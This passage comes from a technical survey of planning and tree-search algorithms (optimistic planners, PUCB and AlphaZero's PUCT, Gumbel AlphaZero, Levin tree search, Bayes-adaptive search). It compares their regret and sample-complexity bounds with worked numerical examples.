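κ = 1 occurs, for instance, when one of two actions always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. The bound on the all-ones path stays at 10, while a single zero lowers it for good, so OPD goes straight down. After 45 expansions its regret bound is below 0.1. Expanding the whole tree to the same depth would take 3.5 × 10^13 expansions. In the tree with the hidden leaf, by contrast, every node above the rewarded leaf is near-optimal, and OPD searches level by level.

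A small κ is a strong assumption. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, relate κ to the proportion of nodes at a given depth that are within ε of optimal. If that proportion is at most of order ε^β, then κ = Kγ^β, where K is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.9, κ = 1.2 requires β = 4.85, so dividing ε by ten must leave only about one in 70,000 of the nodes that qualified before.

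Repeated states can make κ larger than necessary. Leurent and Maillard's graph-based planner merges them, so information about a state tightens the bounds on every path that leads to it. They construct a problem with three states and K actions in which merging reduces κ from K − 1 to 1. They also ran OPD and the graph-based planner on a grid with four moves and a budget of 5,460 calls, which is exactly enough for OPD to search six levels when it finds no rewards. The graph-based planner found the rewards, which were more than ten moves away.

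Leurent and Maillard estimated κ from how fast the regret fell on a sailing problem with random wind, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. Their estimate was about 3.6 for four tree-based planners, including UCT, and 1.2 for a graph-based one. At the slopes they measured, halving the regret takes about 30 million times the budget for the tree-based planners and ten times the budget for the graph-based one.

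Leurent and colleagues extend OPD to a planner that has several candidate models and doesn't know which is right. They simulate each action sequence in all M models, use the lowest total as u, and add the same γ^d/(1−γ). The regret rate keeps its form, but κ is defined by worst-case values, and each expansion takes M times as many calls. In a driving simulation where other cars' routes were unknown, their planner's worst return in 100 episodes was 8.99, compared with 2.09 for a planner that picked one model at random and 9.83 for one that knew the true model.

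### Random rewards and fixed action sequences

When rewards are random, a planner has to estimate them from repeated trials. Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Open Loop Optimistic Planning*, studied planners that search over fixed sequences of actions, chosen without regard to the states they lead to. Their algorithm, OLOP, divides its budget into M trajectories of L steps, where L is about ln M/(2 ln(1/γ)). It replaces each reward in u with an upper confidence bound, the average plus √(2 ln M/T) after T trials of the sequence up to that step. For an error of ε it needs a number of calls of order

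(1/ε)^max(2, log κ/log(1/γ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Munos also proved that its worst-case rate is the best possible. At γ = 0.9, noise makes a difference to the rate only when κ is below 1.23. A hundredfold cut in regret then takes 10,000 times the budget, however small κ is.

The error here is relative to the best fixed sequence, which can be worse than the best policy. In the machine problem with three days left and a good machine, the best sequence is to run it every day, for a value of 1.864. A policy that services the machine on the second day if it is worn gets 2.098. Planning again after each real step recovers some of that loss, but the first action can still be wrong. Suppose one action leads to a sure reward of 0.6, and another flips a visible coin and then gives a reward of 1 for naming the side it landed on. A fixed sequence chooses the side before the flip, so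 it is right half the time. OLOP therefore values the coin at 0.5 and takes the 0.6, and a larger budget does not correct this. If transitions are deterministic, the best fixed sequence is as good as the best policy.

*Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning* (Leurent and Maillard, 2019) found that OLOP also explores badly at small budgets. With 1,000 calls and γ = 0.8, OLOP runs 90 trajectories of 11 steps, and the confidence term is 3/√T, where T is the number of times a step has been tried. A step with an average reward of 0.8 therefore has an upper bound above 1 until OLOP has tried it 225 times, but OLOP has only 90 trajectories. OLOP scores each sequence by the smallest bound among its opening segments. While the step bounds exceed 1, each added step raises the total, so all sequences with the same first action get the same score and the search becomes uniform.

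Leurent and Maillard's version, KL-OLOP, uses confidence bounds that stay between 0 and 1, and has the same proven rate as OLOP. On a highway-driving task and a grid world, OLOP needed roughly 3,000 calls to find good actions, and KL-OLOP needed about a tenth as many. Leurent and Maillard also store only the part of the tree that the search has visited. Without this, planning 11 steps ahead with five actions at each step would require bounds for about 49 million complete sequences.

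OLOP requires known ranges for the rewards and the noise. Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, removed this requirement for deterministic transitions. Their planner, PlaTγPOOS, opens a scheduled number of nodes at each depth, choosing those with the highest estimated total reward without computing confidence bounds. It repeats this for several sample sizes in case the noise is large, and it samples deep nodes less because discounting shrinks their errors.

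When the noise is large, with range b, PlaTγPOOS matches OLOP's rate with n/b² in place of n. OLOP uses the range its designer supplies, so a guess ten times too high increases the budget it needs by a factor of 100. Without noise, PlaTγPOOS matches OPD's rate up to logarithmic factors, including a nearly exponential fall in regret when κ = 1.

PlaTγPOOS can also search much deeper than OLOP, but only with a large budget. When it opens n nodes, its depth limit is n/(2(log₂ n + 1)²), which is 24 levels for n = 10,000 and 1,141 for a million. At γ = 0.9, OLOP reaches 28 levels with 10,000 simulator calls and about 48 with a million.

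Bartlett and colleagues tested PlaTγPOOS and OLOP on a problem that rewards patience. Repeating an action earns 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, while switching earns 2 at once but restarts the count. PlaTγPOOS collected more reward at all four noise levels, from b = 1 to b = 50, even when OLOP had the correct ranges.

### Random transitions

With random transitions, a policy is itself a tree. If each action has up to N possible next states, the policy branches up to N ways at every step.

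In 2014, Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos, in *Optimistic planning in Markov decision processes using a generative model*, applied optimism to these policy trees. Their planner, StOP, keeps upper and lower bounds on the values of partial policies. It simulates a policy of depth d until the sampling error is no larger than γ^d/(1−γ), the most that later rewards could add, and then extends the most promising policy by one step. With high probability it finds an ε-optimal action within

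(1/ε)^(2 + log κ/log(1/γ) + o(1))

calls, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as ε shrinks. Here κ measures the growth of the set of states that near-optimal policies have a real chance of reaching, and it can be as large as KN. If only the root offers a choice of action, κ is 1 and StOP needs about 1/ε² calls, as many as it takes to estimate an average.

StOP needs few simulator calls for what it guarantees, but it needs far too much computation. With two actions and two possible next states per action, a policy of depth five ends in 32 states, and extending it by one step creates 2^32, or about four billion, new policies. Szörényi and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient as presented and describe a faster version in an appendix.

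TrailBlazer, introduced in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016), avoids listing policies and instead stores all information in the nodes of an ordinary search tree. A parent node requests estimates from its children with separate limits on bias and variance, because averaging over many next states reduces independent noise but not a shared bias. If an action has 1,000 different sampled next states, each can therefore return a very noisy estimate. A state needs more than one simulation only while its best action is still undecided.

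TrailBlazer estimates the value of a state to within ε, with high probability, in

(1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ)/log(1/γ) + o(1))

calls, where κ is between 1 and K. A different bound, (1/ε)^(2+d), covers infinitely many next states. The number d measures how hard it is to tell good actions apart near the optimal paths, and may be infinite. If the best action in every near-optimal state beats the others by at least some fixed gap, d is 0 and the planner needs about 1/ε² calls.

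TrailBlazer's constants are too large for ordinary use, although Grill and colleagues describe it as easy to implement and efficient. With two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, its confidence intervals separate the actions only after more than three million samples of each, even if one action is worth 10 and the other 0, the widest gap possible.

MDP-GapE, from *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020), needed at most 19,000 calls where sparse sampling needed billions. It keeps confidence intervals for rewards and transition probabilities, and computes each action's upper bound from the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the samples. At the root, it compares its current best action with the strongest challenger and simulates whichever has the wider interval. Deeper in the tree, it takes the action with the highest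 upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound exceeds the best action's lower bound by no more than ε.

For a horizon of H steps, its bound on the number of calls is of order

H² Σₐ N(KN)^(H−1) / max(Δₐ, Δ, ε)²,

up to logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the root actions, Δₐ is the gap between action a and the best one, and Δ is the smallest gap. Large gaps at the root help, but the factor (KN)^(H−1) remains on every problem.

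The experiments used 200 random problems with five actions, two next states and γ = 0.7. At ε = 0.2, MDP-GapE made a median of 340,000 calls and at most 2.3 million, compared with 3 × 10^16 for sparse sampling. It never lost more than 0.003. TrailBlazer did not finish even at ε = 1.

The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they used narrower confidence intervals than its proof requires. Every run still met its target. The number of calls grew roughly as (1/ε)^3.9, compared with an exponent of about 8.5 in the bound. Including constants, the bound at ε = 1 is about 10^13 calls if no gap exceeds ε.

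For γ = 0.9, two actions and, where transitions are random, two next states, the bounds give these exponents of 1/ε:

| Planner | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Practical to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | 0 (logarithmic) | 6.6 | yes |
| OLOP, relative to the best fixed sequence | 2 | 6.6 | yes |
| PlaTγPOOS | 0 without noise, 2 with large noise | 6.6 | yes |
| StOP | 2 | 15.2 | no |
| TrailBlazer | 2 | 13.2 | no |
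| MDP-GapE | 13.2 | 15.2 | yes, with narrower intervals |

Of the three planners, only the one with the weakest bound on easy problems has worked in practice with random transitions.

### Valid bounds and unknown budgets

OPD can't fail the way UCT does on the D-chain, because its bound on a branch is never below the true value. It neglects a branch only while another could still be better. In the worst case, every node is near-optimal, so κ equals K and the search takes about as long as exhaustive search to the same depth. OLOP, StOP and MDP-GapE use bounds that hold with high probability rather than certainty. TrailBlazer isn't optimistic, but it too discards an action only when valid confidence intervals rule it out. PlaTγPOOS has no such bounds and relies on its fixed schedule to keep exploring at every depth.

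These planners can run without a value for κ, but setting a budget in advance requires one. At γ = 0.9, a designer who expects κ = 1.2 would allow about 3,000 expansions to reduce regret by a factor of 100. If κ turns out to be 2, that budget reduces regret by a factor of only 3.4. Computing κ would require the optimal values that the search is meant to find.

A planner with valid bounds can still compute an upper bound on its loss after the search. For OPD, the loss from the recommended action is at most the largest b minus the largest u. In the example with actions A and B, this bound is 9.5 − 1.18 = 8.32 after two expansions. That is nearly useless, but the planner can recompute the bound at every step and stop once it is small enough. MDP-GapE's stopping rule does the same with confidence intervals. PlaTγPOOS can't compute such a bound because it doesn't know the range of the rewards,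 so it has no upper limit on the value of unexplored branches.

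## PUCT: the rule with a proof and the rule AlphaZero uses

Optimistic planners start with no information about which actions are good. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, starts with a prior, the weights that a trained network puts on the actions before the search begins. A good prior can save most of the work of a search. PUCB, one rule for using a prior, has a proved regret bound. Rosin (2009) designed it with Go in mind and presented it in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*. AlphaZero uses a different rule, PUCT, which has no such bound.

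### A bandit rule with a predictor

Rosin considers a bandit with K options and payoffs between 0 and 1. Before the first trial, a predictor gives each option i a weight Mᵢ > 0, and the weights add up to 1. On trial t, PUCB takes the option with the largest

x̄ᵢ + √(3 ln t/(2sᵢ)) − (2/Mᵢ)√(ln t/t),

where x̄ᵢ is the option's average payoff and sᵢ the number of times PUCB has tried it. An untried option counts as having an average of 1 and no bonus, and on the first trial the penalty is simply 2/Mᵢ. The first two terms are nearly the same as in UCB1. The third is a penalty for low weight, which fades as the trials go on.

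For every n > 1, the expected cumulative regret after n trials is at most

(17/M*)√(n ln n),

where M* is the weight on the best option. UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(Kn ln n), so PUCB gains most when there are many options and the predictor favours the right one.

Regret over n trials can never exceed n, so the bound is informative only when n/ln n is greater than (17/M*)²:

| Weight on the best option | Trials before the bound is informative |
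|---|---|
| nearly 1 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 10,700 |
| 0.1 | 370,000 |
| 0.01 | 51 million |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. Even if AlphaZero had used PUCB on a plain bandit, the bound would have been uninformative at that budget for any prior. In its chess matches, it searched about 80,000 positions per second for a minute per move, or about 4.8 million positions. With that many trials, the bound is informative only if the best move has a weight above 0.03.

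### How the proof works

Like the proof for UCB1, Rosin's proof counts the trials of inferior options. It has four parts:

1. Untried options. If Mᵢ is at most M*/(1.61√n), the penalty keeps option i's score below that of the best option throughout, so PUCB never tries it. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 1.61√n/M* options are left. Their first trials cost at most 1 each.
2. Misleading averages. At trial t, the chance that an average of a given number of payoffs misses its mean by more than the bonus, in a given direction, is at most t⁻³. Adding this up over all sample sizes and trials gives at most π²/3 extra trials per option, for a total cost of 5.3√n/M*.
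3. Options with weight above M*/2. There are at most 2/M* of these. When the averages are not misleading, each trial of one costs at most twice its bonus plus the best option's penalty. Even if PUCB spends every trial on them, the total is below 11√(n ln n)/M*.
4. Options with weight M*/2 or less. Their larger penalties limit how often PUCB tries them. Option i costs at most 3Mᵢ√(n ln n), so together they cost at most 3√(n ln n).

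The sum is at most 14√(n ln n)/M* + 7√n/M*. When n is above 500, the second term is less than 3√(n ln n)/M*, which gives the constant 17. For smaller n, the bound exceeds n, so it holds trivially.

If option i has probability Pᵢ of being the best one, the expected bound is 17√(n ln n) × Σ Pᵢ/Mᵢ. Rosin shows that the sum is smallest when the weights Mᵢ are proportional to √Pᵢ. Using the predictor's probabilities themselves as weights (Mᵢ = Pᵢ) makes the sum equal to K, the number of options, which is no better than giving every option the same weight. If one of 100 options has a 90% chance of being best and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally, square-root weights reduce the sum from 100 to about 17.

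### AlphaZero's rule

At each node, AlphaZero takes the action a with the largest

Q(a) + c_puct P(a) √N/(1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's average value so far, P(a) its prior, n(a) its number of visits and N the total for all actions at the node. The two rules differ in these ways:

| | PUCB | AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the prior | sets a penalty, which the rule subtracts | multiplies the exploration bonus |
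| Bonus after n of N trials | √(3 ln N/(2n)) | c_puct P √N/(1+n) |
| Untried option | average of 1, minus the penalty | default value, such as 0, plus the bonus |
| Payoffs | independent, with fixed means | change as the search below the node changes |

PUCB is much slower to try an option that the predictor dislikes. Take two options with weights 0.9 and 0.1, where the favoured one always pays 0.5. PUCB first tries the other at about trial 13,800. AlphaZero's rule, with c_puct = 2 and a default value of 0, tries it on simulation 21. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the figures are about 2.3 million and 812, so even AlphaZero's rule would not try the second option in a search of 800 simulations. (In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root, which sometimes raises such a weight.)

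Rosin's proof fails for AlphaZero's rule at several steps. One step requires a bonus large enough to make misleading averages rare. Suppose the best action has half of all N visits and a prior of 0.5, with c_puct = 2. Its bonus is then about 2/√N, and the concentration inequality bounds the chance of a misleadingly low average at e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, however large N becomes. For PUCB, the corresponding bound at 800 trials is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Because the 1.8% applies to every trial, the bound on total loss grows in proportion to N and is no longer useful.

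The search may still recover from a misleading average, because an action's bonus grows while the search visits other actions. On a bandit without noise, the rule would have a good regret bound. Once it has tried the best action, it picks an action with gap Δ only while c_puct P√N/(1+n) is at least Δ, so the inferior actions together add at most c_puct √N to the regret, which is about 57 with c_puct = 2 and 800 simulations.

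The limit on the number of options tried can fail too. In a lost position, where every move has a negative value, an untried move with a default value of 0 outranks the tried moves once their bonuses have shrunk, so the search eventually tries every move. Finally, the proof compares options by their fixed means, but actions inside a search tree do not have fixed means. Rosin's bound cannot be extended to trees unchanged, because AlphaZero's rule with a uniform prior takes double-exponential time on the D-chain.

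Weichart (2025) points out in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that AlphaZero's developers presented PUCT as a variant of PUCB but never published a complete proof of the connection. Rosin himself had written that it remained to be seen whether PUCB could be adapted for practical use in Go.

### What the visit counts track

A justification for AlphaZero's rule came later, from Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They showed that the visit counts approximate the solution of an optimization problem. Let K be the number of actions, and define

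π̂(a) = (1 + n(a))/(K + N) and λ_N = c_puct √N/(K + N).

Here π̂(a) is the share of visits that went to action a, counting one extra visit for each action. AlphaZero's score is then exactly Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/π̂(a).

Now consider choosing a probability distribution y over the actions to maximize

Σ Q(a)y(a) − λ_N Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/y(a)).

The first sum is the expected value under y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to y, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to y(a) is

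Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/y(a),

which is AlphaZero's score with y in place of π̂. At the maximum, these derivatives must all equal the same number α, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would increase the total. The solution is therefore

π̄(a) = λ_N P(a)/(α − Q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The visits follow π̄ because the search never gives the next visit to an action that has more than its target share, π̄(a). AlphaZero's score equals α + λ_N P(a)(1/π̂(a) − 1/π̄(a)), which is below α when π̂(a) > π̄(a). Both distributions sum to 1, so at least one action has π̂(a) ≤ π̄(a) and scores at least α. The search picks the action with the highest score, so it never picks one that scores below α.

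Suppose one action has an estimated value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.2, and another has a value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.8. With c_puct = 2, the target share of the better action is 27% after 50 simulations, 55% after 800 and 94% after 80,000. The weight λ_N falls roughly as 1/√N, so the search stays close to its prior when there are few simulations. An inferior action's share also falls only as 1/√N. Frankston and Howard (2026) illustrate this in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* with two slot machines that pay 1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. With c_puct = 2 and equal priors, the worse machine's target share is still 2.4% after 10,000 simulations.

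The policy π̄ is nearly optimal according to the search's own estimates. Its average value is exactly α − λ_N, and α is at least as large as the highest Q, so its average value is below the highest Q by at most λ_N, which is 0.07 for two actions and 800 simulations.

This is not a regret bound, because Q contains the search's own estimates, which may be wrong. On the D-chain, the visits at each node can stay close to their target while the search still undervalues the path to the best payoff. Grill, Altché and colleagues prove that every visit share is within (K − 1)/(K + N) of the target if the target stays fixed, but the target moves whenever Q or N changes.

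They also tested agents that use π̄ instead of the visit counts to search, act and train. The baseline was MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model. In the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has up to 18 actions, the new agent did much better with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed about equally well with 24 or more. With only 5 visits, the counts are a crude summary of the search, and most of the gain came from replacing them as the training target. Frankston and Howard use π̄ throughout the tree and divide simulations among actions according to the prior alone. This lets the network evaluate many positions at once. With 1,024 simulations in the board game Othello, the search took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390.

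### Building rules from bandit bonuses

Weichart reverses this argument to add a prior to bandit rules that lack one:

1. Write the exploration bonus as a factor that depends only on N, times a function h of the visit share π̂(a).
2. Find a convex function f whose derivative is −h.
3. Use f to define a penalty for moving away from the prior, Σ P(a) f(y(a)/P(a)).
4. Derive the selection rule for this penalty. It is the original rule with h(π̂(a)) replaced by h(π̂(a)/P(a)).

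For UCB1, h(x) = 1/√x, and these steps give the bonus c√(P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a))), with the prior under the square root. Grill, Altché and colleagues had already proposed this bonus. The same steps give AlphaZero's rule only if they start from √N/(1+n), which is not UCB1's bonus.

Weichart applied the method to UCB-V, a bandit rule that explores less when an option's payoffs vary little. With σ(a) as the observed standard deviation, the two new bonuses are

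- UCT-V-P: √2 σ(a) √(P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a))) + 3P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a))
- PUCT-V: √2 P(a) σ(a) √N/(1 + n(a)) + 3P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a)).

The second keeps AlphaZero's √N/(1+n) form in its first term.

Weichart tested UCT-V-P and PUCT-V on two-armed bandits, artificial trees and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In the bandit tests, each rule had lower regret than its counterpart without variance. However, the settings labelled low and high variance were nearly the same. One had success rates of 0.895 and 0.900, and the other had 0.890 and 0.895. On artificial trees with 1,000 simulations and a uniform prior, the advantage grew with the depth and width of the tree. In MinAtar, with 64 simulations per move during training, UCT-V-P consistently beat the version without variance. PUCT-V beat AlphaZero's rule on two games with random events and did about as well on deterministic ones. Running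 times were essentially unchanged.

UCB1's regret bound does not carry over to the version with a prior, because multiplying the bonus by √P makes it narrower than the proof requires. At P = 0.01, the bonus is a tenth of its original width, and after 800 trials the concentration inequality guarantees only that the chance of a misleading average is at most 77%.

### Gumbel AlphaZero and policy improvement

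A weaker guarantee is that the move chosen by search is, on average, at least as good as one sampled from the prior. AlphaZero does not always meet this standard. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the third has a nonzero reward, which is 1. With two simulations, AlphaZero's rule visits the first two moves, assuming it starts with the highest prior. Choosing by visit counts then gives a reward of 0, while sampling from the prior would give 0.25 on average. Training on those counts would also train the network to avoid the only good move.

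Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, attribute such failures to root actions that the search never visits. Their replacement, Gumbel AlphaZero, works as follows at the root:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail.
2. Keep the k actions with the largest g(a) + ln P(a). This is equivalent to drawing k different actions according to the prior.
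3. Divide the simulations evenly among these actions in rounds. After each round, keep the half with the largest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function.
4. Play the last action left.

*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), a chemical-engineering application, gives an example with 200 simulations and 16 actions. The number of actions halves each round, from 16 to 8, 4 and 2, with 3, 6, 12 and 28 simulations per action in the respective rounds. This halving method aims at low simple regret, whereas AlphaZero's rule comes from bandit methods for cumulative regret.

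The guarantee has a short proof if Q is accurate. The action A with the largest g + ln P is a sample from the prior, and the search always includes it among the k. If the search plays another action B instead, B has a lower g + ln P but a higher total, so σ(Q(B)) exceeds σ(Q(A)) and B is the better action. The search therefore does at least as well as playing A for every draw of the random numbers. In the three-move example with k = 2, the good move is among those tried 55% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to values, the expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

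*When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) concludes that this search can improve a policy even with a minimal number of simulations. But the guarantee depends on accurate action values at the root, as *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states, and three simulations per action may not provide them. If the estimates are wrong, the search can switch from a good action to one that only looks better. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, which may not be among the k. In experiments, the algorithms in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* matched the state of the art on Go, chess and Atari, and with few simulations they did significantly better than earlier algorithms.

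### Levin tree search

For deterministic problems with a recognizable goal, a prior can give a guarantee for the whole tree. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, define the probability π of a path as the product of the priors of its actions. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always expands the node with the smallest d/π, where d is the length of its path. It reaches a goal after at most

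min d/π

expansions, where the minimum is over all goal nodes.

Let c be the value of d/π at the first goal the search reaches. The search expands nodes in order of this ratio, so every node expanded so far has d ≤ cπ. The path to each leaf of the expanded tree contains at most d nodes, so the number of expanded nodes is at most c times the sum of the leaves' probabilities. That sum cannot exceed 1, so the search expands at most c nodes.

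For a goal 20 steps away, the bound is 165 expansions if the prior gives each correct action a probability of 0.9. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.01, the bound rises to about 14,800, and if all of them are 0.5, it is 21 million. With a budget of 800 expansions, the search is certain to find any 20-step solution whose actions have prior probabilities with a geometric mean of about 0.83 or more.

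Including the length d forces the search to return to other branches. Without d, the search could follow a single branch forever if that branch were an endless chain with only one action at each step, because π never decreases along such a chain.

The guarantee depends on the prior but not on value estimates, so misleading rewards like those in the D-chain cannot delay the search. A designer can limit the damage from a bad prior by averaging the network's path probabilities with those of a uniform policy. The bound is then at most twice the better of the two separate bounds.

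Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their network solved about 65% of the levels when it chose actions without search. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000, using 6.6 million expansions in total, or 5.0 million when they mixed 1% uniform probability into the network's action probabilities at each step. LAMA, a standard planner, also solved every level, with 3.2 million expansions. Levin tree search still used fewer expansions than LAMA on most levels and found shorter solutions.

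Levin tree search can be wasteful when many paths lead to a goal. If half of all nodes at depth d of a binary tree are goals and the prior is uniform, it expands at least 2^d nodes, while sampling random paths finds a goal in about d ln d steps. It also ignores any information about which states are close to a goal. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) adds an estimate of how close each state is. With a perfect estimate, finding a single goal at depth 20 of a binary tree takes 21 expansions, compared with a bound of 44 million without one. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to language models, using probabilities over possible next reasoning steps as the prior and limiting the number of model queries.

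## Bayes-adaptive search: planning while the model is still uncertain

The planners discussed so far use a simulator that behaves like the real problem. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only beliefs about how that environment works, and it revises them using the evidence its own actions produce. Bayes-adaptive search includes this future learning in the plan, which makes the search tree much larger.

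### Beliefs as part of the state

Suppose the agent starts with a probability for each MDP it might be in. After every step, Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into an updated belief b. The Bayes-adaptive MDP treats the pair (s, b) as the state, and its optimal value satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′, b′)].

The expectation is over a model drawn from b, and over the reward r and next state s′ drawn from that model. The new belief b′ is b updated on r and s′. An optimal policy for this larger problem is called Bayes-optimal.

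Take two options and γ = 0.9. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 every time with probability 0.2, and otherwise never pays anything. B's expected payoff is only 0.2, and choosing A forever is worth 5. But an agent that tries B once, and returns to A if B pays nothing, gets

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.6.

If B's chance of being good were 0.05, the same plan would be worth 4.78, and the Bayes-optimal agent would never try B. The break-even chance is 1/11. At γ = 0.5, it rises to 1/3 because later rewards count for less. Information has value only through the later rewards it makes possible, so the formula contains no separate bonus for it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from exploring.

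Solving such a problem exactly is rarely possible, because the belief depends on everything the agent has observed. With four actions and two possible next states for each, there are 8^20, or about 10^18, histories of 20 steps. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) point out in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that even a guaranteed approximation is intractable in general. Bandits with independent options are an exception, because the Gittins index, computed separately for each option, identifies the best choice. A common shortcut is the mean MDP, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as holding the belief fixed during planning. In the example, the mean MDP gives B a payoff of 0.2 forever, so the agent never tries B.

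### How BAMCP searches

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) applied UCT to this problem in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Their planner, BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), builds a tree whose nodes are histories. Each simulation works as in ordinary UCT, except that BAMCP first draws one complete model from the agent's current belief. That model generates every next state, both inside the tree and beyond it, where a simpler rollout policy chooses the actions. After each real step, the agent updates its belief and searches again.

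BAMCP improves its rollout policy as the agent gains experience by running Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values without a model, on the real transitions. In the experiments, rollouts took the action with the highest learned value half the time and a random action otherwise. BAMCP also samples only the parts of a model that a simulation uses, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

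### Why one model per simulation is enough

Applying UCT directly to the Bayes-adaptive MDP would require computing a new belief at every node. BAMCP applies Bayes' rule only at the root and draws a model from the resulting belief for each simulation, a technique called root sampling. The sampled models that reach a node are distributed according to the posterior given that node's history, so BAMCP doesn't need to compute that posterior.

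Now suppose B's reward is noisy. A good B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, a bad one with probability 0.3, and the agent considers them equally likely. Out of 1,000 simulations that try B, about 500 use a model in which B is good, and about 400 of these produce a reward. Of the 500 in which B is bad, about 150 produce one. The node for "tried B, got 1" therefore receives about 550 simulations. B is good in 400 of them, or 73%, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule.

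Guez and colleagues prove by induction that this holds at every node. The proof requires that the search choose actions without using the model drawn for the current simulation. If the search chose B a second time only when the drawn model was good, every simulation that reached the next node would have a good model, and the search would overvalue B.

### The convergence theorem and its debt to UCT

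BAMCP ignores rewards beyond the first depth d at which γ^d Rmax < ε. The theorem states that, for a suitable exploration constant c, its value estimate at the root converges in probability to a value within ε/(1−γ) of the Bayes-optimal one, and that the bias falls as O(log N/N) after N simulations. For γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and a final error of 0.1, ε must be 0.005 and the search must go 104 steps deep.

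The proof first shows that root sampling produces the same distribution of simulations as UCT on the Bayes-adaptive MDP, then takes convergence and its rate from the 2006 analysis of UCT. The first step is sound, but the rate depends on the flawed induction in that analysis. Convergence in the limit still holds for finitely many states and actions, because the cutoff makes the history tree finite and the elementary argument for plain UCT applies. Guez and colleagues suggest an exploration constant c > Rmax/(1−γ), or c > 20 for rewards up to 1 at γ = 0.95, but they used c = 3 in their benchmark experiments.

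They also compared BAMCP's decisions with Gittins indices for a choice between a sure payoff of 0.5 and an uncertain option, with γ = 0.95. BAMCP converged slowly when the two options were nearly equal in value. In one such case, the uncertain option had an expected payoff of 0.472 but was still the better choice, with a value of 10.088 against 10.084, so a wrong choice would lose only 0.004 in value.

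### Hidden states and POMCP

Root sampling comes from POMCP, a planner for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent gets observations but does not see the full state. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness start each simulation by drawing a hidden state from the current belief, then search a tree of actions and observations. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special case in which the hidden part of the state is the model, which never changes.

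POMCP stores its belief as a collection of sampled states. After a real observation, it keeps the states whose simulated observation matches the real one, so it needs only a simulator, not explicit probabilities. This let it plan in a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states. With too few samples, though, the collection can run out of states that fit what the agent has seen. The convergence theorem assumes an exact belief and takes its O(log N/N) rate from the same UCT analysis.

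Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, replace POMCP's logarithmic bonus with the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues. This extends the MDP result to POMDPs, so the error of the root estimate can shrink like 1/√n after n simulations. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a finite depth and a positive minimum probability for every observation that can occur. The same change should give BAMCP a finite-budget bound on finite problems, though the bound may again be far too large to use.

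### Two planners built on sparse sampling

Sparse sampling also works on a Bayes-adaptive MDP because its running time does not depend on the number of states, but the computation it requires is as impractical as before.

Bayesian sparse sampling, the method of Wang and colleagues, grows the tree unevenly until it reaches a fixed number of nodes. At each decision it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the belief at that node, solves it and follows the best action, so the search tries actions that might be best more often. The method estimates the value of each leaf by multiplying the highest expected payoff under the current belief by the number of steps left. It then backs up these values, averaging over outcomes and maximizing over actions. Because the number of nodes is capped, the guarantee no longer holds. In tests on bandits with five independent options, the method did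 about as well as ordinary sparse sampling with the same number of nodes. It did clearly better when actions were continuous and similar actions had similar payoffs.

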